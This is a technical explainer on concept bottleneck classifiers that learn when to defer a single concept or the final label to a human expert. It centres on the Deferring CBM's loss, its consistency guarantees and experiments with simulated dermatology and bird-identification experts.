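# Deferring to a human expert on a concept or on the final label in concept-bottleneck classifiers

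## Concept bottlenecks, interventions and learning to defer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts a set of named features of the input, called concepts, which a person could check by looking. It then predicts the final output, called the task label, from those concepts alone. In dermatology, the input might be a photograph of a skin lesion, the concepts "dotted", "pigmented" and "irregular vascular structures", and the task label melanoma or not. An expert can help at either step. When the model's prediction is uncertain, it can defer the whole case to a dermatologist for diagnosis. It can also defer a single concept, such as whether the lesion has irregular vascular structures, and use the dermatologist's answer to predict the label.

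*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) gives an example of deferring to an expert on concepts rather than on the final label. A model assigns a lesion a 62% probability of melanoma, below the 90% safety threshold, so it withholds its diagnosis. An expert then confirms that the image shows dots and irregular vessels, and with those two concepts fixed, the model can make a diagnosis.

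Asking a dermatologist for a diagnosis conveys only that the model is unsure, and the answer replaces the model's output entirely, so anything the model extracted from the image goes unused. Asking about the vessels instead identifies the feature in doubt and lets the model still use its other concept predictions. The question is probably also less work to answer. It leaves a record that a colleague can check later, showing that the diagnosis changed because someone judged the vessels irregular. These advantages assume that the diagnosis depends on the vessels, both in the clinic and inside the model, and either assumption may be wrong.

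### The two halves of the model

In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted named features first and used them to predict the label, but end-to-end neural networks later overtook these systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach in a general form. A concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept values, and a task predictor $f$ maps those values to a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A developer can convert an ordinary neural network into this form by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. Every training example needs concept annotations as well as a label.

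There are three ways to train the two halves. Independent training fits $g$ to predict the concepts and separately fits $f$ to predict the label from the true concept values, so $f$ receives $g$'s imperfect predictions only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on $g$'s outputs, which lets $f$ adapt to $g$'s systematic errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus a weighted concept error, which can distort the predicted concepts in ways that reduce the label error.

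These choices matter once a person intervenes, which means replacing a predicted concept value with their own, after which $f$ recomputes the label. Suppose, with invented weights, that the melanoma score is −2, plus 2 times the value for "dotted", plus 3 times the value for "irregular vessels". The logistic function turns this score into a probability. If the encoder outputs 0.5 for both concepts, the score is 0.5 and the probability of melanoma is 62%. A dermatologist who sets "irregular vessels" to 1 raises the probability to 88%. Setting "dotted" to 1 as well raises it to 95%, past the 90% threshold. If she instead sets "irregular vessels" to 0 and leaves "dotted" at 0.5, the probability drops to 27% and melanoma is no longer the more likely label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the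 encoder misses a sparrow's striped chest and a user corrects the predicted species by changing that one concept. The paper also reports a test of such corrections with 705 participants.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues measured how much correcting concepts could improve predictions on knee X-rays. Their data held 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The label was a four-level grade of osteoarthritis severity, from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts described features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They replaced predicted concept values with stored true values in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Replacing two of the ten cut the root mean square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best once every concept was correct, which is consistent with its $f$ having been trained only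 on true values. One joint model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse when true values replaced its predicted ones.

The corrections in this experiment came from an "oracle", a lookup of the dataset's own annotations, not from a radiologist. The researchers treated these annotations as ground truth, though most came from a single reader. For participants whose knees never reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, readers had not assessed most of the concepts, so the researchers followed earlier work and set the missing values to zero. "Correcting" a concept to zero for these participants therefore partly reveals the grade that the model is supposed to predict. The result shows how much the predicted label improves when corrections agree with the dataset, but it is weak evidence of how much a radiologist's corrections would help. Koh and colleagues wrote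 that a claim about humans and models working together would need more careful human studies.

### Learning to defer

Unlike an oracle that never errs, a real expert makes mistakes, so the expert's corrections are not always worth having. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* as a way to train a model to account for a particular expert's strengths and weaknesses. The system consists of a model $m$ that predicts the label, an expert $h$ whose behaviour training cannot change, and a selector $s$ that chooses between them. It outputs the model's prediction if $s(x)=0$ and the expert's if $s(x)=1$.

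Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the goal as a zero-one loss. In the notation used here (theirs assigns the letters differently) it is

$$L(m,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{s(x)=0\}\,\mathbb{1}\{m(x)\neq y\}\;+\;\mathbb{1}\{s(x)=1\}\,\mathbb{1}\{h\neq y\}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is the true label. The product before the plus sign counts cases that the model kept and got wrong, and the product after it counts cases that the expert received and got wrong. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases and over the expert's answers, which may vary from one occasion to the next. The loss weights the model's and the expert's mistakes equally. If the model keeps 80 of 100 lesions and misdiagnoses 4, and the expert takes the other 20 and misdiagnoses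 3, the loss is 0.07.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best selector for this loss defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the input as the model's best guess. The basic loss ignores the expert's time. With a penalty λ for each question put to the expert, the selector defers only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least λ. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the dermatologist has an 80% chance, the selector defers to her when λ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15.

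Mozannar and Sontag show that training a classifier together with the selector, which decides when to defer, can work better than training the classifier in the usual way and comparing it with a separate estimate of the expert's accuracy. In their constructed example, the data fall into two groups, the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can draw only a straight boundary. A classifier trained on all the data fits neither group well, whereas one trained with the selector can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly. The gain comes from the model's limited capacity, so it should be smaller for a large network with plenty of data, though an expert with information that the model lacks would still be worth consulting.

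Learning to defer requires a record of the expert's own answers, including wrong ones, on cases where the truth is known. Such records are hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag also used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray experiments.

### Intervention, abstention and deferral

Intervention, abstention and deferral all bring a person into the prediction. In an intervention, the person decides when to act. For example, a radiologist reviews the predicted concepts and changes one she disagrees with. In abstention, the model makes no prediction when its confidence is low, regardless of the expert's accuracy. In deferral, the model passes a question to the expert when the expert is expected to do better on it than the model.

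Madras and colleagues use a melanoma example to distinguish abstaining from deferring. Suppose a model does badly on melanomas that lack pigment, and the doctor does even worse. An abstaining model would still pass every suspected case to the doctor, whereas a deferring model would keep these cases and make its uncertain predictions, because passing them on would add errors. Where the doctor is excellent, a deferring model may hand over even cases about which it is fairly confident. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, likewise criticise the long tradition of abstaining classifiers, which they trace back to 1957, because the training ignores the people who will decide the rejected cases.

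Madras and colleagues prove that if the expert's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to learning to abstain with a suitably adjusted penalty. A perfect expert meets this condition, so an experiment that simulates one cannot show deferral adjusting to where a particular person goes wrong, which is what distinguishes it from abstention.

In Joren and colleagues' procedure for the skin lesion, the model first abstains from diagnosing and then selects concepts for an expert to check, a step they call confirmation. The selection depends on the model's uncertainty and the cost of each check, but not on the expert's error rate.

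### Coverage, calibration, completeness and leakage

Coverage is the share of predictions that the model makes itself. If a model classifies 100 lesions with ten concepts each and defers 50 of the 1,000 concept values and 8 of the 100 diagnoses, its concept coverage is 95% and its task coverage is 92%. An accuracy figure for a deferring system means little without its coverage, because a system that defers every prediction to a simulated perfect expert scores 100%.

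A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the lesions to which it assigns a 70% probability of melanoma are melanomas. Joren and colleagues rely on the standard result that a calibrated model predicting only when its confidence is at least 90% will be right on at least 90% of the cases it keeps. An uncalibrated model has no such guarantee. Poor calibration also harms deferral, because the selector has to compare the model's chance of being right with the expert's. If the model's confidence is 85% on a kind of lesion where it is right 65% of the time, it will keep cases that should have gone to a dermatologist with 75% accuracy.

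A concept set is complete if it suffices to determine the task label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier that lacks the concept "scales" and so has no sound way to recognise a reptile from its remaining concepts. Once the concepts of a complete set are known, the input carries almost no further information about the label, so $I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a completeness score based on how accurately a model's predictions can be recovered from the concept scores alone. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness normal in real datasets, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every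 feature that a future task will need. Deferring on concepts may therefore leave the label undetermined even when the expert answers every concept question correctly.

Leakage is information about the label that predicted concept values carry beyond what the concept names mean. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave a CBM two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even in a set that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so a predictor using only them should have been 50% accurate, but the CBM reached 69%. The encoder output probabilities, which differed slightly between digits that looked a little like a 4 and digits that did not, and $f$ could use these differences to predict the label. This happened under sequential training, where the encoder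 had never seen the odd-or-even labels.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities ("soft" concepts) provide about the label once the yes-or-no ("hard") values are known. When a dermatologist replaces 0.37 with 1, she gives the concept its true value but also erases any extra information the 0.37 carried about the label. If $f$ relied on that information, her correct answer can make the diagnosis worse. Joren and colleagues train the two halves independently, partly to avoid this, so that $f$ learns only from true concept values.

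Researchers usually treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign, even necessary, when the concepts are incomplete, because a model that uses only the named concepts must discard evidence it needs. On bird photographs, CBMs with less task leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. This defence of leakage requires that training also keep the label error low when a person supplies every concept value. That requirement addresses whether corrections still help. It does less for a reader who wants the listed concepts to account for the whole diagnosis, but no CBM can offer that with an incomplete set of concepts, whether or not it leaks.

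### What interventions assume about the expert

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to two assumptions behind the standard account of interventions. The first is that the expert knows when to intervene. To find the wrong value among ten knee concepts, a radiologist has to review all ten, which may take as much work as grading the knee herself. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, an expert would have to review 112 concepts. The second assumption is that the expert is always right. Koh and colleagues assumed in their bird experiments that human experts make no mistakes in identifying concepts, and they acknowledged that this made their results optimistic.

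In confirmation, the model picks the concepts to check, so the expert doesn't need to know when to step in. The expert must still be right, because Joren and colleagues restrict their method to concepts that the expert can detect correctly and treat a confirmed value as the truth. Deferral at the level of concepts, as in the Deferring CBM of Pugnana and colleagues, removes both requirements. The model learns from the expert's own answers whether to defer to the expert on each concept, so training needs the expert's answer for each concept, mistakes included, alongside the true value.

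## Training a model to defer on each concept and on the label

Pugnana and colleagues released the Deferring CBM as a preprint in March 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The model has one small classifier for each concept and one for the label. Each classifier has an extra possible answer that means "ask the expert". It learns when to defer from the expert's recorded answers, so nobody has to mark in advance which cases should go to the expert.

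### From the image to the label

An ordinary classifier for a yes-or-no concept has two outputs, "absent" and "present". The Deferring CBM adds a third, ⊥, which means deferring to the expert. The label classifier likewise has one output for each class plus ⊥. Each output has a score. In the simplest version, the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives shares that add up to 1. The classifier returns the output with the largest share.

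Suppose the input is a photograph of a skin lesion and the concept classifiers produce these shares, which are invented for illustration:

| Concept | Absent | Present | ⊥ | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 | Present (model) |
| Pigmented | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.44 | Absent (model) |
| Irregular vessels | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.46 | The dermatologist's answer |

The model predicts the first two concepts itself and defers to the dermatologist on the third, the vessels. If she answers "present", the label classifier receives the concept vector (1, 0, 1). It might then give melanoma a share of 0.50, "not melanoma" 0.06 and ⊥ 0.44. Melanoma has the largest share, so the model makes the diagnosis itself. If she answers "absent", the vector is (1, 0, 0), and the shares might be 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45. The largest share is now that of ⊥, so the model defers to her on the diagnosis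 too.

Each concept classifier works from the image, not from the other classifiers' results. The model can therefore send the dermatologist all its questions about a lesion at once, but an answer about the vessels cannot make a question about pigment unnecessary. The label classifier works only from the completed concept vector, without the image or a record of which values came from the dermatologist. If two lesions have the same vector, the model therefore either diagnoses both or defers both to the dermatologist. A deferred diagnosis is easy to trace because it depends on a short list of named values. However, a blurred photograph cannot cause the model to defer the diagnosis unless the blur changes one of those values.

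### Charging for errors and for questions

The zero-one loss of Mozannar and Sontag counts the mistakes of a model and an expert on a single label. Pugnana and colleagues apply the same count to every concept as well, and add the deferral cost λ each time the model asks. Let $V$ stand for any concept or for the label, $v$ for its true value, $m_V$ for the classifier's output and $h_V$ for the expert's answer. The loss is

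$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{V}\;\mathbb{1}\{m_V\neq\bot\}\,\mathbb{1}\{m_V\neq v\}\;+\;\mathbb{1}\{m_V=\bot\}\big(\mathbb{1}\{h_V\neq v\}+\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The loss is the sum of the penalties for each concept and for the label. If the model makes a prediction itself, the penalty is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If it defers, the penalty is λ, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. For example, suppose a lesion has ten concepts and λ = 0.1. If the model predicts eight concepts and gets one wrong, defers on two that the dermatologist answers correctly, and then predicts the diagnosis correctly itself, the loss is 1 + 2(0.1) = 1.2.

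This loss changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and minimising it exactly is computationally intractable even in simple settings. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

Pugnana and colleagues derive their surrogate from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed true values most probable. The system can produce the true value in two ways. The classifier can return it, or the classifier can return ⊥ and the expert can supply it. Writing $s_V(k)$ for the share of output $k$, the probability of a correct result is $s_V(v)+\mathbb{1}\{h_V=v\}\,s_V(\bot)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the concepts and the label gives the part of the likelihood that training can change, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. The preprint then splits the logarithm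 of each two-part probability into two separate logarithms:

$$\sum_{V}\;\Psi_V(v)\;+\;\mathbb{1}\{h_V=v\}\,\Psi_V(\bot),\qquad \Psi_V(k)=-\log s_V(k).$$

The first term rewards a classifier for giving a large share to the true value, whatever the expert answered. The second rewards it for giving a large share to ⊥, but only when the expert was right.

The split changes the objective. Suppose that the vessels are present, the dermatologist also answers "present", and the classifier gives "present" 0.6, ⊥ 0.3 and "absent" 0.1. The exact likelihood depends only on the total of 0.9, so swapping 0.6 and 0.3 would not change it. The split loss depends on both shares, and in this case it is lowest when each is 0.5. The preprint supports the split with an inequality, which shows that the split loss is an upper bound on the exact loss but does not show that the two have the same minimum. The consistency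 theorem therefore justifies the split loss better than its derivation from a likelihood does.

For a single decision, the exact version matches a loss that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proposed for ordinary learning to defer in *Who Should Predict?*. They note that training with this loss makes the classifier complement the human, so the classifier may have a high error rate on the cases it defers. To address this, they add a cross-entropy term that rewards the classifier for fitting every case. The split loss already has such a term, because $\Psi_V(v)$ applies whether or not the expert was right. This matters for a Deferring CBM because a person may want to know what the model would have predicted for a concept it deferred.

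### When the model defers

The penalised loss brings the deferral cost into the surrogate:

$$\sum_{V}\;\Psi_V(v)\;+\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}\{h_V=v\}\,\Psi_V(\bot)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{h_V\neq v\}\sum_{k\neq\bot}\Psi_V(k).$$

The term $\Psi_V(v)$ is unchanged. The factor $1-\lambda$ shrinks the reward for deferring to an expert who was right. When the expert was wrong, the sum multiplied by λ rewards the classifier for giving larger shares to all its ordinary answers, which leaves less for ⊥.

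The rule for deferring follows from this loss by a short derivation. Consider all the cases that look the same to one classifier. Suppose that the classifier's best answer is right on a fraction $p$ of them and the expert is right on a fraction $q$. Averaging the loss over these cases puts a weight on each $-\log s_V(k)$:

- The best answer gets weight $p$ from the first term and $\lambda(1-q)$ from the last, so its total is $p+\lambda(1-q)$.
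- The output ⊥ gets weight $(1-\lambda)q$.

A weighted sum of negative logarithms is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights. After ideal training, ⊥ therefore has the largest share when

$$(1-\lambda)q \;>\; p+\lambda(1-q).$$

The term $-\lambda q$ cancels from both sides, leaving $q-\lambda>p$. This is the margin rule for the zero-one loss, under which the expert's accuracy must exceed the model's by more than λ.

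For the irregular vessels, $p=0.70$ and $q=0.85$. At λ = 0.1, the best answer has weight 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.715 and ⊥ has weight 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the model defers to the dermatologist. At λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.68, so the model uses its own answer. The decision switches at λ = 0.15, which is $q-p$, the difference between the two accuracies. The third row of the table of shares corresponds to the same accuracies at λ = 0. Its two ordinary shares add up to 0.54, and dividing 0.38 and 0.46 by that total gives about 0.70 and 0.85.

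The preprint's appendix also derives a shorter penalised loss without the last term, and this form appears in the proof of the consistency theorem. By the same derivation, the model defers under this loss when $(1-\lambda)q>p$. This rule is suitable if the penalty applies only when the expert is right. The last term is necessary if the penalty applies to every question put to the expert. The two rules lead to the same decision in the vessels example, but not always. With $p=0.55$, $q=0.70$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the model keeps the decision under the margin rule because 0.50 is less than 0.55, but defers under the shorter loss because 0.56 is greater than 0.55.

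The last term also has the drawback of raising the weight of every possible answer, including wrong ones, which shrinks the differences between shares. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a deferral cost makes classifiers underfit in this way, and that the effect grows with the number of classes. The effect is slight for a yes-or-no concept. In the example with λ = 0.1, the best answer gets a share of about 40% and ⊥ about 43%. With the same accuracies and 200 bird species to choose from, those shares fall to about 15% and 16%, and a small estimation error can reverse the decision. The label classifier is therefore more exposed to this problem than the concept classifiers.

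Pugnana and colleagues tested the effect of λ, the penalty for deferring, on a synthetic dataset whose concepts fully determined the label, with a simulated expert who was always right. With a perfect expert, the model keeps a decision only when its own chance of being right is at least 1 − λ. Raising λ should therefore increase coverage, the share of predictions the model makes itself. Label coverage rose from about 30% at λ = 0.05 (with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points over five runs) to about 83% at λ = 0.15. Accuracy fell as λ rose but stayed above that of a standard CBM.

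An ordinary classifier with a ⊥ output and no concepts made only 6% of the label predictions itself at λ = 0.05 and 55% at λ = 0.15. The Deferring CBM probably needed fewer diagnoses from the expert because the expert had already corrected some of its concepts. Task coverage doesn't count the concepts deferred to the expert, so the comparison doesn't show that the Deferring CBM deferred less overall.

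Pugnana and colleagues describe this trade-off differently in the two versions of their abstract. In the preprint, high performance and interpretability come "at the cost of deferring more to humans", while in the published version the model achieves them "by deferring only when needed". The published wording fits the rule better if "needed" means that the expert's advantage exceeds λ. The model can still defer most of its decisions when λ is low and the expert is excellent.

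### What the consistency theorem guarantees

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines a surrogate as Bayes-consistent if minimising its expected value over all measurable functions also minimises the expected deferral loss over the same functions. These functions include practically any rule that maps inputs to scores. The guarantee therefore applies to an ideal case in which the classifier can represent any rule and every relevant probability is known from the data, and a particular network trained on a few thousand images may still make poor decisions.

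Earlier work proved that surrogates of this kind are consistent for a single decision. Pugnana and colleagues extend the result to many decisions with a lemma. If one function depends only on $\theta_1$ and another only on $\theta_2$, then the pair that minimises their sum consists of a minimiser of each function. Training a Deferring CBM on the summed surrogate therefore amounts to solving a separate learning-to-defer problem for each concept and for the label, each with its own consistency guarantee.

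The lemma applies only when the classifiers have separate parameters. Suppose two concept classifiers shared one parameter $\theta$ and had losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. The first loss is lowest at 0 and the second at 1, but their sum is lowest at 0.5, where neither loss is at its minimum. The guarantee for each surrogate applies only at that surrogate's minimum, so it would not cover either classifier.

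Independent training also lets the concept and label losses be minimized separately, because the label classifier learns from the true concept values. In joint training, the label classifier receives the concept classifiers' outputs, so its loss depends on their parameters as well as its own, and the losses can no longer be minimized separately. Pugnana and colleagues leave finding a consistent loss for joint training as an open problem. In the announcement *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, the first author, Pugnana (2025), writes that the paper's surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if the concepts are independent.

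With independent training, the theorem does not fully cover how people would use the model, because at test time the label classifier receives a completed vector in which both the model and the expert may have made mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time when a certain vector is accurate, the dermatologist is right 85% of the time on such cases, and λ is 0.05. The classifier learns to make these diagnoses itself. If errors in the concept values reduce its accuracy on that vector to 75%, it should defer, since 0.85 − 0.05 is more than 0.75. It will still make the diagnoses, because it was not trained on vectors with those errors. The more mistakes the concept values contain, the more the label classifier will tend to overestimate its accuracy.

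A second gap comes from the limits of real networks. Ideally, whenever networks of a given size can represent a classifier and a selector that together make no mistakes, minimising the surrogate over those networks would find such a pair. This property is called realizable $H$-consistency, where $H$ is the set of functions that the networks can represent. According to the review of these losses in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the earlier surrogates that generalise cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses lack this property. Researchers proposed an alternative in 2023 that has it, but left open whether it was also Bayes-consistent. A proof of Bayes-consistency is therefore a reason to prefer one loss to another, but only tests on data can show whether the trained model defers well.

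### Frozen encoders and the asymmetric softmax

Pugnana and colleagues train one image network in advance, freeze it, and use its internal representation as the input to every concept classifier. Training a separate large network for each of the 112 bird concepts would waste computation, because every network would have to learn to detect the same edges, colours and shapes. Each concept classifier is a small three-layer network, and another small network predicts the label from the concept values. Because the image network is frozen, the concept classifiers share an input but no trainable parameters, so the lemma about sums still applies.

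For the birds, the researchers trained the image network for 100 passes through the data to predict the species. For CIFAR-10H, a set of small everyday images with human labels, they used an existing network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images. They then trained the small classifiers for up to 100 passes, stopping early if the validation loss had not improved for ten. On the bird data they also reweighted the concept losses, because many concepts appear in only a few images. They trained a new model for every value of λ, so a clinic following this procedure would have to retrain the small classifiers, but not the image network, whenever the price of a dermatologist's time changed.

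Freezing the network narrows what the theorem covers, because the concept classifiers can at best make good decisions given the frozen representation, which may lack something visible in the image. Training a network to recognise species may not preserve a feature that does not help to distinguish them, even if that feature is one of the 112 concepts. The representation may also lack information that predicts the expert's accuracy. If people misread a concept mainly in dark photographs, and the representation discards brightness, the classifier cannot learn to avoid deferring to them on those photographs.

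For their experiments, Pugnana and colleagues replaced the ordinary softmax with the asymmetric one from *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) to improve calibration. Under the ordinary softmax with no deferral cost, the ideal share of ⊥ is $q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the expert's accuracy, so dividing the share of ⊥ by the sum of the other shares recovers $q$. Since $q$ is at most 1, the share of ⊥ should never exceed one half, but the ordinary softmax does not enforce this limit. If a trained network gives ⊥ a share of 0.6, the expert's implied accuracy is 0.6/0.4, or 150%.

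The asymmetric softmax computes two separate estimates. With scores $a_k$ for the ordinary answers and $a_\bot$ for deferral, they are

$$\hat p=\frac{\max_k e^{a_k}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}},\qquad \hat q=\frac{e^{a_\bot}}{e^{a_\bot}+\sum_k e^{a_k}-\max_k e^{a_k}}.$$

The estimate $\hat p$ is a softmax over the answers, excluding ⊥. The estimate $\hat q$ uses the same formula with ⊥ in place of the best answer. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 7 for the best answer, 3 for all the others together and 17 for ⊥. Then $\hat p$ is 7/10, or 0.70, and $\hat q$ is 17/20, or 0.85. With an ordinary softmax over the answers and ⊥ together, the same scores would give an estimated expert accuracy of 1.7. Both asymmetric estimates lie between 0 and 1, and $\hat q$ exceeds $\hat p$ exactly when ⊥ has the highest score, so the comparison between the model and the expert is unchanged. Cao and colleagues show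 that the surrogate is still consistent.

With bounded estimates, a request for a dermatologist's help could include the model's estimates of its own accuracy and hers on the concept. The bounds keep both estimates between 0 and 1, as probabilities must be, but their accuracy still depends on the data and the network.

### What the design leaves out

The Deferring CBM learns when to defer to one particular expert. A clinic with several dermatologists would need a separate ⊥ output for each, and the obvious extension of the loss has a flaw that Liu and colleagues analyse. Each additional expert adds weight to the deferral outputs, which leaves smaller shares for the ordinary answers. If the correct diagnosis has probability 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the gap between the two diagnoses' shares is about 28 percentage points with one expert who is right 80% of the time. With five such experts,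 the gap shrinks to 10 points, and the classifier has more trouble learning which diagnosis is correct.

Liu and colleagues found this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds of its own and 75% accurate on the other dogs. As they added experts, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, although the experts as a group knew more. For each training case, their remedy counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who answered correctly. They developed it for classifiers with a single output, but it could in principle apply to each concept in a Deferring CBM, because the model's loss is a sum of single-output losses.

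The deferral cost λ is the same for a concept as for the label. Pugnana and colleagues call this assumption potentially impractical, because correcting a concept should be easier than giving a diagnosis. If a glance at the vessels takes ten seconds and a full diagnosis takes five minutes, one λ cannot represent both. Using a separate cost for each concept and for the label would not break the consistency argument, since the lemma allows a different loss for each part of the sum. It would be harder to measure how much time or effort each deferral takes the expert. The loss also does not limit how many times the model defers on one case. If the expert has a sufficient advantage on 40 of the 112 bird concepts, the model will defer on all 40.

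Treating the concepts as independent leaves some of the information in the expert's answers unused. If a dermatologist confirms that a lesion has no pigment, it can't have an "irregular pigment network", but the classifier for that concept keeps its original output and may still defer to the expert. Pugnana and colleagues suggest that future work arrange the concepts in a hierarchy.

The loss also gives every concept the same weight, regardless of how much it matters to the label. The invented melanoma score from earlier starts at −2 and adds 2 for "dotted" and 3 for "irregular vessels", while "pigmented" does not affect it. With λ = 0.1, if the model is right about pigment 60% of the time and the dermatologist 90%, the model will defer to her on pigment, although her answer cannot change the diagnosis. If the model is right about the vessels 75% of the time and she is right 80% of the time,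 it will not defer to her on the vessels, although irregular vessels raise the probability of melanoma in a dotted lesion from 50% to 95%. Equal weights make sense when the clinic wants an accurate record of every concept, but if it mainly wants a correct diagnosis, the expert's time would be better spent on the vessels.

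## How the expert's accuracy changes what is deferred

A Deferring CBM passes a concept or the label to the expert when her accuracy on it exceeds the model's by more than λ, the penalty for deferring, so a more accurate expert should receive more questions. For a yes-or-no concept, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so even a perfect expert is worth asking only while λ is below 0.5. The limit is 0.3 for an expert who is right 80% of the time and 0.1 for one who is right 60% of the time.

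At λ = 0.05, the model should defer to a perfect expert on every concept it has less than a 95% chance of getting right. This threshold falls to 75% for an expert who is 80% accurate and to 55% for one who is 60% accurate. These thresholds assume ideal training and an expert who is equally accurate on every case. Trained networks may miss them, and real people make more mistakes on some cases than on others.

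### Simulated experts on synthetic data

Pugnana and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial examples, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. Their simulated expert gave the right answer with a probability of 100%, 80% or 60%, which they set separately for the concepts and for the label. With an expert who was perfect on both, the averages over five runs were:

| λ | Label accuracy | Label accuracy without concept deferral | Label coverage | Concept coverage |
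|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 98.0% | 88.0% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 95.0% | 88.4% | 83% | 36% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 84.4% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 83.8% | 83.1% | 99% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 83.0% | 83.2% | 100% | 100% |

The third column comes from a version that could defer only on the label. The other columns describe the full model.

The full model's label coverage was well above that of the deferring classifier without concepts, but at λ = 0.15 the expert still supplied nearly two-thirds of the concept values. A clinic that looked only at label coverage would therefore badly underestimate her workload.

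The expert's concept answers improved the labels. At λ = 0.10, the version without concept deferral predicted the same share of labels itself as the full model (83%), but its accuracy was 88.0%, seven points lower. However, a version that could defer on concepts but not on the label reached only about 91% accuracy at λ = 0, even though the perfect expert supplied every concept. Since all the concept values were correct, the remaining errors came from the step between the concepts and the label.

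The model also tended to keep the concepts it predicted correctly. At λ = 0.15, about 3% of the concept values it kept were wrong, compared with about 15% for concept classifiers that could not defer. Concept coverage reached 99.5% at λ = 0.40 and 100% at λ = 0.50, in line with the limit for a perfect expert.

These results used the asymmetric softmax. With the ordinary softmax, the model predicted 26% of the concept values itself when deferring carried no penalty, even though a perfect expert could never have done worse. At λ = 0.50 it deferred 17% of them, although under the rule it should have deferred none. Both losses have the same consistency guarantee, but in this experiment deferral followed the expert's accuracy far more closely with the asymmetric one. Joint training, which the guarantee does not cover, made little difference, with label accuracy of 94.0% at λ = 0.15.

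Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring to a person raises accuracy only where the person is more accurate than the model. Their weaker simulated experts can test only part of this claim, because they err at random with the same probability on every example, and deferral then reduces to abstention. Experiments with such experts can show whether the model defers less often as the expert gets worse, but not whether it identifies the images that a person misreads.

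### An expert who misreads birds

In the experiment with bird photographs, the simulated expert's accuracy was less uniform. The dataset, CUB, records how certain its annotators were about each of the 112 concepts. Pugnana and colleagues used these ratings to draw the expert's concept answers at random, so she erred more often where the annotators had been unsure, but her species labels were always correct.

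When λ was 0.05 or less, the model's accuracy was close to 100%, but mainly because it deferred almost every label to the perfect expert. Label coverage was 75% at λ = 0.10 and 89% at λ = 0.50. Over this range, concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%, which leaves five or six wrong concepts per bird. The full model was no more accurate on the label than the version that could defer only on the label, whereas concept deferral added seven points on the synthetic data.

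The preprint is inconsistent about which of the expert's answers were perfect. According to its description of the data and its discussion of the results, her species labels were perfect and her concept answers were fallible, but the caption under the results states the reverse. The results show that the caption is wrong, because a system that defers almost every label can reach 100% accuracy only if the expert's labels are right. The caption for the CIFAR-10H results contains the opposite error, so the two captions were probably swapped.

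Pugnana and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the expert's mistakes on concepts. These mistakes probably mattered so much because the expert made them on the same photographs that were hard for the model. If a branch hides a bird's belly, both an annotator and the concept classifier have little evidence of its colour. In two of the preprint's examples, the concepts that the simulated expert got wrong, such as the colour of the upper tail, were not visible in the photograph.

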